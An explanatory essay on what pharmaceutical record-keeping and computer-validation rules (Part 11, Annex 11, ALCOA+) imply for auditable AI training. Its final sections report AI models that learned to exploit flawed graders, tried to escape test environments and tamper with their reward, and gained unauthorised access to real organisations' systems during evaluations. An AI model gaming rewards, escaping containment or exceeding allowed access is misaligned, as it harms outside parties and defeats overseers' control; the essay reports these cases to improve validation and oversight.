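# What pharmaceutical electronic record and system validation rules imply for auditable AI training

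## What are the pharmaceutical record rules, and what is there to audit in AI training?

Pharmaceutical record rules are the laws, regulations and official guidance that govern what a drug maker records while making and testing a medicine, and how it keeps those records. They also cover the computers that hold the records. A firm has to show, for instance, that its laboratory software does what the firm relies on it to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules in the United States, and national inspectorates enforce them in Europe under common European Union guidelines.

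Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time. Like drug makers, their developers run a long production process that outsiders do not see, then publish test results at the end. Auditable training would leave records good enough for someone outside the team to check what the developer did. Whether the pharmaceutical rules can help depends on what they require and what a training run leaves behind.

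### Why inspectors read records

Nobody can tell from a tablet whether the operator weighed the right powder or cleaned the mixer first. Laboratories can test only a small sample of a batch, because testing a tablet usually destroys it. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a firm that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If 200 tablets in that batch were contaminated, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 99 times out of 100. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to build quality in at every step, and its inspectors examine how a firm works as well as what it makes.

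Inspectors mostly arrive after the work is over, so they depend on paper and files. PIC/S, a co-operation scheme among national medicines inspectorates, tells its inspectors in its *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) that the effectiveness of an inspection is "determined by the reliability of the evidence provided to the inspector". If a firm can rewrite its records unnoticed, inspectors can establish very little by reading them.

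The rules are known collectively as GxP, for "good practice", where the x stands for the activity. Good laboratory practice covers safety studies done before human trials, good clinical practice covers the trials, and good distribution practice covers storage and transport. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers production, the activity most like training a model. The American version is called CGMP, with a C for "current", because the FDA expects firms to stay up to date, and equipment that was top of the line 20 years ago may no longer be good enough.

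### The layers of law

The US rules are based on a statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) describes the two most relevant sections. Section 501 treats a drug as adulterated if its maker's methods, facilities or controls fall short of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). Section 704 lets inspectors examine everything in the plant that bears on whether a drug is adulterated, including records.

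The detailed duties are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which the government updates online as the eCFR. Title 21 covers food and drugs, and its Part 211 covers finished medicines. Part 211 is an example of a predicate rule, the industry's term for a rule that requires a record to exist in the first place. A laboratory that never writes down a failed test has broken Part 211, even if its software is good. The eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), also in Title 21, sets the criteria by which the FDA will trust an electronic record or signature as much as a paper one. It applies to electronic records that other FDA regulations require or that firms submit to the agency. When the FDA relaxed its enforcement of some of Part 11 in 2003, it added that firms must still keep their records according to "the underlying predicate rules".

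Guidance is the lowest layer. The FDA's 2018 guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. A firm may take a different approach if it still satisfies the statute and the regulations. The guidance is still worth studying because it shows how the FDA interprets its own rules.

Europe has a similar stack of directives, followed by a GMP guide with numbered chapters and annexes. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) covers computerised systems and is formally guidance on interpreting the GMP principles in the directives. Under it, a computer that replaces a manual task must not increase the overall risk of the process. The European authorities and PIC/S have been revising this text and the chapter on documentation, and drafting a new Annex 22 on the AI tools that drug makers use in their own plants. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a news item on the European Medicines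 Agency's work plan, gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for all three. Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, 2026, as the consultant Sachin Bhandari noted in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

### The batch record and the quality unit

A batch is the quantity of a drug that a firm makes in one production cycle, and each batch has its own record. The American rule, in the eCFR's *Batch production and control records*, requires "complete information relating to the production and control" of every batch. Under the draft European text, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, the record gives the product's name and batch number, and the times when production started, passed each significant stage and finished. It identifies the people who carried out each significant step and, where appropriate, those who checked them. It lists the batch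 number and weighed quantity of every starting material, so that an investigator can trace a bad ingredient to every product that contains it. It also covers the equipment used, the results of checks during processing, and the yield at several stages. An unexpected yield can help reveal a problem, since too much product suggests that someone added something without recording it.

The record follows an approved formula and instructions. Any unplanned departure from them, called a deviation, needs a note and a signed authorisation. Under the draft, firms must keep batch documents for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer.

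Someone outside the production team then reads these records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 211 Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires every firm to have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. This unit, usually called the quality unit, is independent of production, so the people under pressure to ship a batch do not make the final decision on it. The unit also sees unfavorable results. Even when an investigation gives the laboratory a sound reason to discard a test result, FDA guidance calls for keeping the original figure in the file with the report that justifies discarding it. In the EU, a named individual, the Qualified Person, certifies each batch before sale.

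### ALCOA+

Regulators use the acronym ALCOA+ to summarize what makes a record trustworthy. ALCOA stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. PIC/S defines all nine terms. The FDA's guidance warns against many of the laboratory habits that violate these principles, including shared logins, notes on scrap paper and unexplained aborted runs.

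| Attribute | What it requires | A laboratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person or system that did the task or made the change, and when | Three analysts share one login, so an altered result could be the work of any of them |
| Legible | A reader can make out the record and take only one meaning from it | A worksheet gives a weight as "23", with no unit |
| Contemporaneous | Staff or instruments record an event as it happens | An analyst jots a reading on scrap paper, copies it into the notebook later and bins the scrap |
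| Original | The laboratory keeps the first capture of the information, in a form that preserves its content | An infrared spectrometer creates a file that analysts can reprocess, but the laboratory keeps only a printout, which may omit the part of the spectrum where a contaminant shows |
| Accurate | The record is a true account of the facts | A balance has drifted out of calibration, and the analyst faithfully copies down its wrong weights |
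| Complete | The record holds everything critical to reconstructing the event, failures included | An analyst aborts one run of a sample and files only the second |
| Consistent | Everyone uses the same conventions for dates, units and rounding | Against a minimum of 95.0%, one analyst rounds 94.96 up and passes the sample; another cuts it to 94.9 and fails it |
| Enduring | The record stays intact for the whole retention period | The only copy of a result is a temporary backup, which the system later overwrites |
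| Available | Reviewers and inspectors can open the record whenever they need it | The file survives, but the laboratory has scrapped the only software that reads it |

A record can have most of these attributes and still be inaccurate. The weights from the faulty balance, for example, may be attributable, legible and contemporaneous, but they are wrong. PIC/S's draft Chapter 4 adds a tenth attribute, traceable, which changes the acronym from ALCOA+ to ALCOA++.

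### The stages of a training run

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Strictly, a training run is one execution of that process, from a starting state to a saved result. A released model usually comes from several runs in sequence, each starting from the saved result of an earlier one.

To train a model, a developer first gathers text, code and images from web crawls, licensed archives and, increasingly, the output of earlier models. Filtering software then removes much of this data, including duplicates, spam, personal details, perhaps material on dangerous pathogens, and copies of the questions that the developer plans to use as tests. Records from this stage can include lists of sources and licences, crawl dates, each filter's code, counts of what each filter removed, and the proportions of the final mix. A developer that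 keeps only the final dataset cannot later show what the filters removed.

In pretraining, the longest stretch of training for many models, the parameters start as random numbers. The software shows the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss for that prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The software works out how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then adjusts them all a little in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the update is

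θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens. (Engineers call the examples in one such step a "batch", which has nothing to do with a drug maker's batch.) The records include the configuration file, the version of the code, the order of the data, the random seeds, the loss at each step and a log of hardware failures. They should also include what people did along the way. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers may go back to an earlier save, skip a stretch of data and carry on, and the reason may survive only in a chat channel.

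Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples of how the model should behave, such as good answers to users' questions. People write some of these examples, and other models generate the rest. The records from this stage are the examples, the instructions given to the writers and, if someone noted it, which model generated which examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a scoring system rates each attempt. The scorer might be a set of software tests or a second model trained on human preferences. The training software then makes the highly rated kinds of attempt more likely. Much of what the model learns from is generated during the run, so the list of sources from the data stage doesn't cover it. The evidence is in the tasks, the scoring code, and the scored attempts, which take up a great deal of storage.

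Throughout these stages, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment. They let a run restart after a crash, and they are the most direct evidence of what the model was at that point. They are also very large, so developers have good reason to delete most of them.

Evaluation means testing the model, including checkpoints saved during training and the candidate for release. Developers measure skills such as mathematics and programming, and test whether the model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. The full record would include the questions, settings, raw answers, scores and number of attempts, of which a published table of results contains only a small part. The two fields also use the word "validation" differently. In machine learning, it means checks on held-out data that guide engineers' choices during training. In the drug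 industry, it means documented evidence that a system or process consistently does what its intended use requires.

To release a model, the developer picks a checkpoint, often compresses it to make it cheaper to run, adds filters and standing instructions, and publishes a report on its tests and safeguards, commonly called a system card. To support the card, the developer should have a record of who approved the release and on what evidence, and an identifier that links the model customers use to the one the evaluators tested. Without that identifier, the test results may describe a different version of the model from the one released.

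### What an auditor would want to know

This process has no equivalent of a batch record to gather its records into one file. An auditor with all of them might want to establish what went into the model, what the developer did to it, and whether the reported tests are complete.

Training data can explain errors that people miss when they check outputs one at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool sorted deviations by risk. Quality staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. Only a site-by-site review of several months' results showed that one packaging site never received a "high" rating. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and when it did not find words such as "sterile", it scored the event low or medium. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and the tool was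 a narrow one.

The treatment of the model matters because a late change can invalidate an earlier finding. If a developer fine-tunes the model again after the safety tests, the result is a model that nobody has tested. Completeness matters because a true result can mislead when others are left out. If a developer runs a test of dangerous abilities five times and publishes only the mildest result, the published number is accurate, but readers would need the other four to see the problem.

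### An auditable process and a safe product

American drug law treats the quality of the manufacturing process separately from the quality of the product. If a firm breaks CGMP, its drugs are legally adulterated, but the FDA explains that this does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with them. They may meet every specification on the label, and the agency usually advises patients to keep taking them. It can still ask a court to seize them without direct evidence of a defect. A firm can also flawlessly document the manufacture of a medicine whose worst side effect nobody has yet discovered. Likewise, an AI developer could keep a full and honest record of training a dangerous model, or chaotic records of training a harmless one.

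Drug makers and AI developers are comparable because both sell products whose history nobody can determine by examining them, and whose tests cover only a small part of what will happen in use. The production record therefore has to supply part of the evidence. Medicines regulators have spent decades learning how to make such records hard to fake. The comparison is limited, though, because a drug maker repeats an approved formula and knows from clinical trials what a batch that follows it will do for patients. A frontier developer may carry out a given training run only once, with no approved formula to check it against, and nobody can yet say which log entries would show that the model is safe.

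## What does 21 CFR Part 11 require, and why did the FDA narrow it?

Part 11 began in 1991, when drug companies met with the FDA to ask how they could go paperless under manufacturing rules written for paper records. The agency set up a task force, invited comments in 1992, proposed a rule in 1994 and published the final version on March 20, 1997. The rule allows electronic records but doesn't require them, so a firm that doesn't trust its computer systems can keep using paper.

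The preamble to the FDA's final rule, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), explains why the agency did not simply extend its paper rules. Altering a paper record usually leaves traces. Software assembles an on-screen record from a database, and whoever writes the query can leave out the bad results. Overwriting a database entry can also destroy the original without leaving any sign of the change. Some public comments made the FDA more certain that it needed a binding rule. Several defended passwords based on the names of pets, and one argued that supervisors should be free to replace their subordinates' signatures on signed records with their own, which the agency regards as falsification.

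### The eleven controls

Section 11.10 lists eleven controls, lettered (a) to (k). Under (a), firms must validate their systems to ensure that they are accurate and reliable, perform consistently as intended, and can reveal invalid or altered records. The FDA's draft required systems to reveal such records "conclusively", but the agency dropped the word after firms objected that nobody holds paper records to that standard. The FDA refused to exempt off-the-shelf software, saying that it generally comes with a disclaimer about its fitness for use.

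Control (b) requires accurate and complete copies for inspectors, in both human-readable and electronic form. Many firms wanted the option of handing over only paper. The FDA replied that a printout may omit details such as when someone sent an email, and that inspectors should be able to search for trends with the same tools the firms use. Control (c) requires firms to keep records retrievable for the whole retention period. One company protested that it replaced its systems about every three years. The FDA answered that the company could scrap its old systems if it converted the records accurately and completely.

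Control (d) limits who can enter the system, and control (g) limits what each person can do there, such as altering or signing a record. The FDA wanted both because an intruder can do harm without opening a record, for example by weakening the password settings.

Control (e) requires an audit trail. The computer itself must make a secure, time-stamped record of what operators do to create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the trail must be kept at least as long as the record it describes. If an operator mistypes an ingredient's lot number and fixes it before pressing the return key, the trail can omit the correction, but it must include any correction made after the number is saved. The draft rule also covered every time the computer wrote to a file. Commenters pointed out that this would include temporary files and memory buffers, and the FDA limited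 the final rule to human actions.

Under (f), the software enforces the order of steps, so nobody can perform or sign for a production step out of turn. Under (h), it checks which device sent a command, which is useful if only one workstation may issue critical commands. These are the only two controls that firms may skip where they are not appropriate. The FDA called the other nine the minimum for a trustworthy system and required them in all cases.

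The remaining controls cover staff and documentation. Anyone who develops, maintains or uses the system needs suitable education, training and experience (i). Written policies must hold individuals responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures (j), because the agency worried that staff would take these less seriously than handwritten ones. Firms must also control the system's documentation and keep a history of its revisions (k), because outdated manuals cause mistakes and instructions for changing the security features could help a forger.

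### Open systems and signatures

These controls are written for closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records' content also control access to the system. In an open system, someone else controls access. The preamble gives the example of a drug company's sales representative who collects doctors' signatures on a laptop. While the representative controls the laptop, the system is closed. If the representative sends the records to a public online service for storage, the service controls access and the system is open. For open systems, Section 11.30 adds measures such as encryption and digital signatures where circumstances call for them. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that lets a reader verify who signed a file and whether it has changed since. An AI developer that stores its training logs with a cloud company may likewise be using an open system, depending on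 who controls access.

Part 11 also governs electronic signatures. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval (11.50). The firm must link each signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means (11.70). Each signature must belong to one person, whose identity the firm has verified, and nobody else may ever use it (11.100). Unless a signature relies on biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The firm must also certify to the FDA, in a document signed by hand, that its electronic signatures are legally binding.

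### Which records count

The predicate rules, not Part 11, determine which records a firm must keep and which of them need a signature.

Part 11 covers a batch record kept in a database because Part 211 requires the record and the firm has chosen to keep it electronically. The controls apply to both the record and the software that manages it. Part 11 does not cover a report typed on a word processor and submitted to the FDA on paper, even though an electronic file existed first. In the preamble, the FDA compares the computer in such cases to a typewriter. A manager's spreadsheet of holiday cover is also excluded if no predicate rule requires it, however much the factory depends on it.

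Whether Part 11 applies to a record can depend on how staff use it. The FDA narrowed the rule in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), guidance under which it may treat the electronic version as the real record if a firm prints a required record but keeps using the on-screen version for regulated work. The agency recommends that firms decide in advance which version they will rely on and write the decision down.

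### The retreat of 2003

The guidance records complaints that some interpretations of Part 11 would unnecessarily restrict electronic technology, which was the opposite of the rule's purpose. Critics also said these interpretations would raise the cost of compliance far beyond what the FDA had expected and discourage innovation without a significant benefit to public health.

The FDA responded by interpreting Part 11's scope narrowly, as in the typewriter cases, and by announcing "enforcement discretion", which means that a requirement stays in the regulation but the agency does not intend to act against firms that breach it. The discretion covered Part 11's requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. For all of these except copying, the agency recommended that firms base their approach on a documented risk assessment. The predicate rules and Part 11's other controls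 and signature rules remained in full force.

Older systems, known as legacy systems, got the most relief. In 1997 the FDA had refused to exempt them because it considered systems below its minimum standards likely to produce unreliable records. In 2003 it stopped enforcing any of Part 11 against systems that were running before the rule took effect on August 20, 1997. To qualify, a system had to have met the predicate rules before that date and still meet them, and the firm needed documented evidence that the system was fit for its intended use.

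The complaints leave out the industry's share of the blame. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion?* (2003) argues that the FDA greatly overestimated how well drug companies developed software, and so underestimated what the rule would cost them. FDA officials then used draft guidance and conference talks to add demands, some of which went well beyond the regulation. But the article mainly blames the companies' own practices. One unnamed firm had trusted a system for nearly 20 years before an FDA challenge led it to discover a design flaw in how the software rounded numbers, which put years of laboratory results in doubt. The article gives no cost figures, so it cannot show how much of the expense was the FDA's fault. If its account is right, though, some of the cost of Part 11 came from learning to build reliable software, which these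 companies needed to do anyway.

The article also warned that risk assessment would become a loophole. Some companies were already citing the draft of the new guidance, published that February, to avoid validating systems that the predicate rules clearly covered.

### The rewrite that never came

The guidance was supposed to be temporary. It said that the FDA anticipated new rulemaking to revise Part 11, although the notice of its release (FDA, 2003) said only that the agency "may revise" the rule. In April 2004, *Electronic Record; Electronic Signatures; Public Meeting* (FDA, 2004) announced a public meeting on June 11 to discuss possible changes. The date clashed with former President Ronald Reagan's funeral, and the agency cancelled the meeting. It did not plan to reschedule, according to The Gray Sheet's *Part 11 meeting canceled* (2004).

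That September the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 (2004), a group of 13 trade associations, petitioned the FDA to revoke Part 11. The Government Paperwork Elimination Act of 1998 already obliged federal agencies to accept electronic records. The coalition also went through section 11.10 and argued that the predicate rules already covered its requirements. This is plainly true for staff training, because Part 211 has a very similar requirement. The argument is weaker for change histories. Part 211 requires "appropriate controls" so that only authorised people change records, and the coalition inferred that firms must document each change to a system. When a commenter made a similar case for medical devices before 1997, the FDA replied that the existing device rule did not address electronic signatures, falsified records or inspectors' access to them.

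The FDA kept the rule without rewriting it. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Regulatory Roundup* (2010) reported that in July 2010 the agency announced inspections to find out how well companies understood and followed Part 11. The blog post *21 CFR Part 11 warning letters* (2010) quotes the agency's drug centre as planning to use the findings to decide on a "possible modification" of the rule. The 2003 policy was still in force then. The eCFR text of August 6, 2026 shows no amendment to section 11.10 since 1997, and the changes elsewhere in Part 11 are mostly exemptions for records that food rules require. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the highlights of an agenda of 43 proposed FDA rules. Those highlights include changes to Part 211 for new manufacturing technologies, but nothing on Part 11.

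### From drug records to training records

The table pairs each control with the closest thing in a typical AI training pipeline. The pairings are analogies, and practice differs between developers.

| Control in 11.10 | FDA policy since 2003 | Nearest object in a training pipeline | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Validation | Relaxed | Tests of the training and logging software against a written specification | Partial: they cannot show how the model will behave |
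| (b) Copies for inspectors | Relaxed | Exported logs, configuration files and test results | Partial: logs are easy to copy, but a checkpoint is huge and no person can read it |
| (c) Retention | Relaxed | Archived data, logs and checkpoints | Partial: storage costs give developers a reason to delete checkpoints |
| (d) Access limits | Enforced | Accounts on the computing cluster, data stores and code repository | Direct |
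| (e) Audit trail | Relaxed | Code history and run logs | Partial: they may omit what engineers did by hand, and administrators may be able to rewrite them |
| (f) Order of steps | Enforced | Software that blocks a release until the required tests finish | Direct |
| (g) Authority checks | Enforced | Permission settings that decide who can start a run or approve a code change | Direct |
| (h) Device checks | Enforced | Credentials that identify the machine behind each log entry | Direct |
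| (i) Staff training | Enforced | Qualifications of engineers and of the people who write or rate examples | Partial: models also write and rate examples |
| (j) Accountability for signatures | Enforced | An engineer's account name on a change | None: an account name is not a legally binding signature |
| (k) System documentation | Enforced, except its audit trail | Instructions for running the pipeline, with their revision history | Direct |

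The direct matches are mostly ordinary computer security, which a developer with valuable models has its own reasons to maintain. All four controls that the FDA relaxed are partial matches. Their cost also rises the most with the number of systems and the volume of records, and a large training run produces an enormous volume of records.

If a legislature copied section 11.10 into an AI law, it might achieve very little, because the section governs only the form of records that some other rule requires. Suppose engineers restart a training run from an earlier checkpoint after the loss jumps, and no law requires them to record why. The developer could delete the chat messages that explain the decision without breaking the copied rule. A law would first have to require the record, and whether any AI law already does is a separate question. The legislature could instead apply the controls to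 every record a developer keeps, but then developers would have a reason to keep fewer. Drug companies that found Part 11 too expensive could go back to paper, but paper is no use to anyone training a frontier model.

The other lesson is that applying the same controls to every record can provoke resistance. Nine of the controls in the FDA's 1997 rule applied to every covered record, whether trivial or critical, although the agency considered the rule flexible because it set no numerical standards for validation or security. Within about six years, the FDA had stopped enforcing four of the nine, partly because of this uniformity and partly because of weak software practice and its own expanding guidance. An AI rule that required the same protection for every chip temperature reading as for the results of a safety test would probably meet the same resistance, with better reason.

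A more durable rule would put strict controls on the few records that important decisions depend on. These might include the final mix of training data, human interventions in a run, all safety test results, and the identity of the released checkpoint. Ordinary backups would be enough for most other records. The rule itself should name the protected records, because if developers chose them, they could use a risk assessment to leave out the inconvenient ones, much as some drug companies did with validation in 2003.

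## How do drug makers validate a computer system, and can a training pipeline be validated?

Part 11 requires firms to validate their systems but leaves the method to them. The draft revision of the European Commission's Annex 11 describes the method in much more detail. PIC/S opened that draft to comment on July 7, 2025, in its *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*. Many firms also follow GAMP 5 (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice), an industry guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering.

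Suppose a factory uses software to work out how much of an active ingredient to weigh. The formula calls for 10 kg of the pure ingredient, but no delivery is perfectly pure, so the software divides 10 kg by the purity the laboratory measured. For a delivery that is 98% pure, the operator needs 10 ÷ 0.98, or about 10.2 kg.

### From intended use to periodic review

The firm first writes down the intended use, meaning what it relies on the software to do, and then breaks this down into user requirements specific enough to test. For example, the software might have to calculate the weight from the laboratory's latest purity figure and reject a purity of zero. Under the draft, the same duty applies whether the firm writes the software, buys it or rents it as an online service, and whether the programmers work to one long plan or in short cycles. A vendor may supply the list of requirements, but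 the drug maker has to review and approve it, and keep it up to date as the system changes.

A risk assessment then determines how much testing each requirement gets. Weights need more testing than screen layout because a wrong weight could harm a patient, and a misaligned column probably could not. The second edition of GAMP 5 also scales the effort to a system's impact, according to TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11 Requirements for Computerised Systems in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*. Under the guide, the effort also depends on how far the software departs from a standard product, so code written for one factory needs more scrutiny than a package that thousands of firms use unchanged.

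The testing has three stages. In installation qualification, staff check that the right version of the software is on the right machine with the right settings, and that instruments such as the scales are calibrated. The draft puts this check first because results from a wrongly installed system may not apply to the intended one. In operational qualification, testers try each function, including at its limits and with inputs it should reject. For example, they enter 98% and expect 10.2 kg, then enter zero and expect an error. In performance qualification, they repeat the testing under real conditions, with the factory's own operators, formulas and network.

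Throughout, the firm keeps a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the tests that cover it. A requirement with no test is a gap. Under the draft, a test that traces to no requirement or specification doesn't count towards validation.

The firm releases the system for use once it has completed and reported the tests. It may release a system with unresolved failures only if a documented assessment concludes that they won't affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The firm must then state in the validation report that the approval is conditional, and follow up on the outstanding work.

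After release, periodic reviews check whether the system is still fit for its intended use. Reviewers look at incidents, access rights and every change since the last review, including the combined effect of changes that were harmless individually. They also compare the system's actual configuration with the approved one to find undocumented changes. Riskier systems need more frequent reviews. In practice, reviews may be much weaker. The blog post *Draft Annex 11 Section 14*, by someone who works in the industry, calls most companies' reviews underwhelming and describes some that did little more than confirm that the system was still running. That is one person's experience, but it is plausible because a careless review that finds nothing looks the same as a thorough one that finds nothing.

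### A correct platform can run a wrong recipe

Drug factories often run production on a manufacturing execution system, a software platform that staff use to build the electronic instructions for each product. The FDA warns in its 2018 data-integrity guidance that qualifying the platform does not demonstrate that a given set of instructions contains the right calculations. In the weighing example, the platform may do arithmetic correctly, but the engineer who set up the product may have typed 10 × 0.98 instead of 10 ÷ 0.98. The operator would then weigh 9.8 kg, about 4% too little, and the platform would still pass every test. The firm therefore has to validate each workflow as well as the platform.

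AI developers have a close equivalent in the evaluation harness, the program that gives a model test questions, collects its answers and scores them. Engineers can test a harness thoroughly, but each new set of questions comes with its own answer key and scoring rule. If the key lists an answer as "0.5" and the rule marks "1/2" wrong, even a sound harness will report a score that is too low. An error that raises the score could make a dangerous model look safe.

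### Matching the effort to the risk

Testing every program in a factory this thoroughly would cost a great deal and often make nobody safer. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends a lighter approach for software whose failure would do little harm. The FDA first issued this guidance on September 24, 2025, and reissued it on February 3, 2026, the day after a revised quality rule for medical devices took effect. It covers software used to produce medical devices, not drugs, although the agency's drug centre was consulted. The FDA's guidance for drug makers also recommends validation in proportion to risk, but without the device guidance's detailed categories.

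A device maker first considers how each software feature could foreseeably fail, even if the failure is unlikely. A feature poses a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Examples include software that controls a temperature essential to the device's safety, and software that accepts or rejects products with little or no human review. The firm should test these features in proportion to the possible harm to a patient or user, and all others in proportion to the possible disruption to production or the quality system. It can generally collect less evidence for features that don't pose a high process risk.

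A software feature's risk class can change when people stop checking its output. The FDA gives the example of software that orders materials and has them delivered to the production line. The process risk is not high if a qualified person inspects the materials before use, because the inspection should catch any mix-up. The risk becomes high if the software also does the inspection.

The European draft expects evidence from test scripts detailed enough for someone to repeat each step. The FDA's device guidance also accepts unscripted testing, in which experienced testers look for faults without step-by-step instructions, often guided by past failures. Unscripted testing suits software that changes every week, but it is harder for an outsider to repeat.

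Under these categories, a program that automatically grades a model's answers during training would be high risk, because it decides what is acceptable without a person checking. A program that only logs the run would probably be in the lower-risk class, where the FDA generally puts software that collects process data for later review. An AI developer should be wary of classifying loggers this way, because although a broken logger won't make a model dangerous, it may destroy the only evidence of how the developer made it.

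### What can be validated in AI training

The FDA's drug guidance distinguishes process validation from checking that software meets its requirements. To validate a process, a firm needs scientific evidence that the process can consistently deliver "quality products".

Filters, loggers, graders and evaluation harnesses each have a defined job, so a developer can write requirements for each one and test whether it meets them. But to validate the process that produces the model, a developer would need a specification of a good model and evidence that the process consistently produces one. A general-purpose model has no fixed intended use to base the specification on, and a single training run can't show consistency. Validating the tools can make the records and test scores more trustworthy, but the developer still has to find out how the model behaves.

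### A filter for test questions

If a model sees the test questions during training, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Suppose a developer uses a filter that compares every training document with a list of test questions and removes any document that matches. To validate the filter, engineers plant 299 test questions in a copy of the training data, in forms representative of those it will meet. The filter catches all of them.

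If the filter's true miss rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99 chance of catching each item. The chance of catching all 299 would be

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

or just under 5%. A worse filter would be even less likely to pass. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, meaning that a filter with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. With 298 items, the chance would be slightly over 5%. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 items and no misses. If they want to allow for one miss at the 1% level, they need 473 items, and they have to choose that plan before they see any results.

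The result applies only to questions like the planted ones. If the engineers planted exact copies, the test doesn't show whether the filter catches paraphrases, translations or a forum post that discusses the answer without repeating the question. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If all 299 came from one web page template, the filter might catch or miss them together, and the test would be little more informative than testing a single item. Even a miss rate below 1% could leave nearly 500 copies in the real data if it originally contained 50,000.

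The test also doesn't measure how much useful text the filter removes, so a filter that deleted the entire dataset would pass. A traceability matrix makes such gaps easier to see because each requirement needs its own test.

| Requirement | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The filter uses the approved list of test questions | Before any other test, compare a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of the installed list with that of the approved list | Questions that the developer adds later |
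| It removes exact copies | Plant 299 representative copies | Rewritten questions |
| It removes paraphrases and translations | Plant a separate sample, written by people who have not seen the filter's code | Kinds of rewriting that nobody tried |
| It keeps ordinary text | Read a random sample of what it removed | Rare subjects that the sample missed |
| It processes all the data | Check that the documents kept and removed add up to the number that went in | Data that reached the model by another route |

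### Graders that reward cheating

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported building training tools faster than it could check them. For reinforcement learning, developers package each task with its scoring code as an "environment". If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring of 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them, and several misconfigurations had caused some runs to train by accident on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

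In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults that included exploitable scoring and broken tasks. It also rebuilt its review process and required each flagged environment to be repaired and pass review again before another training run could use it. A drug maker would call this revalidation. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

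To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments whose scoring a model could exploit. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its test environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that bad graders can produce a badly behaved model, but not how much harm a smaller share of them would do in an ordinary training run, because Anthropic chose only environments with known flaws.

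### Checking the installation before the test

Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations measure how well a model can break into computers, using fictional targets in what should be a sealed network. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose evaluation environments were involved, knew about the misconfiguration.

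Installation qualification should catch this kind of fault. Before the model starts, someone tries to reach the internet from inside the environment and cancels the test if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating the internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and attributed the fault to a misunderstanding with its partner. Under draft Annex 11, a drug maker that relies on a vendor's qualification remains fully responsible for it, even if the two misunderstood each other.

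Without that check, the incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic identified it on July 24. A fourth, from January, was found only in August. Anthropic reported in September that its July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered those runs while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The search program also needed validation. If staff had planted a known case in every store of transcripts, as in the filter example, they might have noticed the gap in July.

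Anthropic now verifies the configuration before every evaluation and asks its outside evaluators to do the same. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape the environment, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should confirm that the task can be solved too, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the limits.

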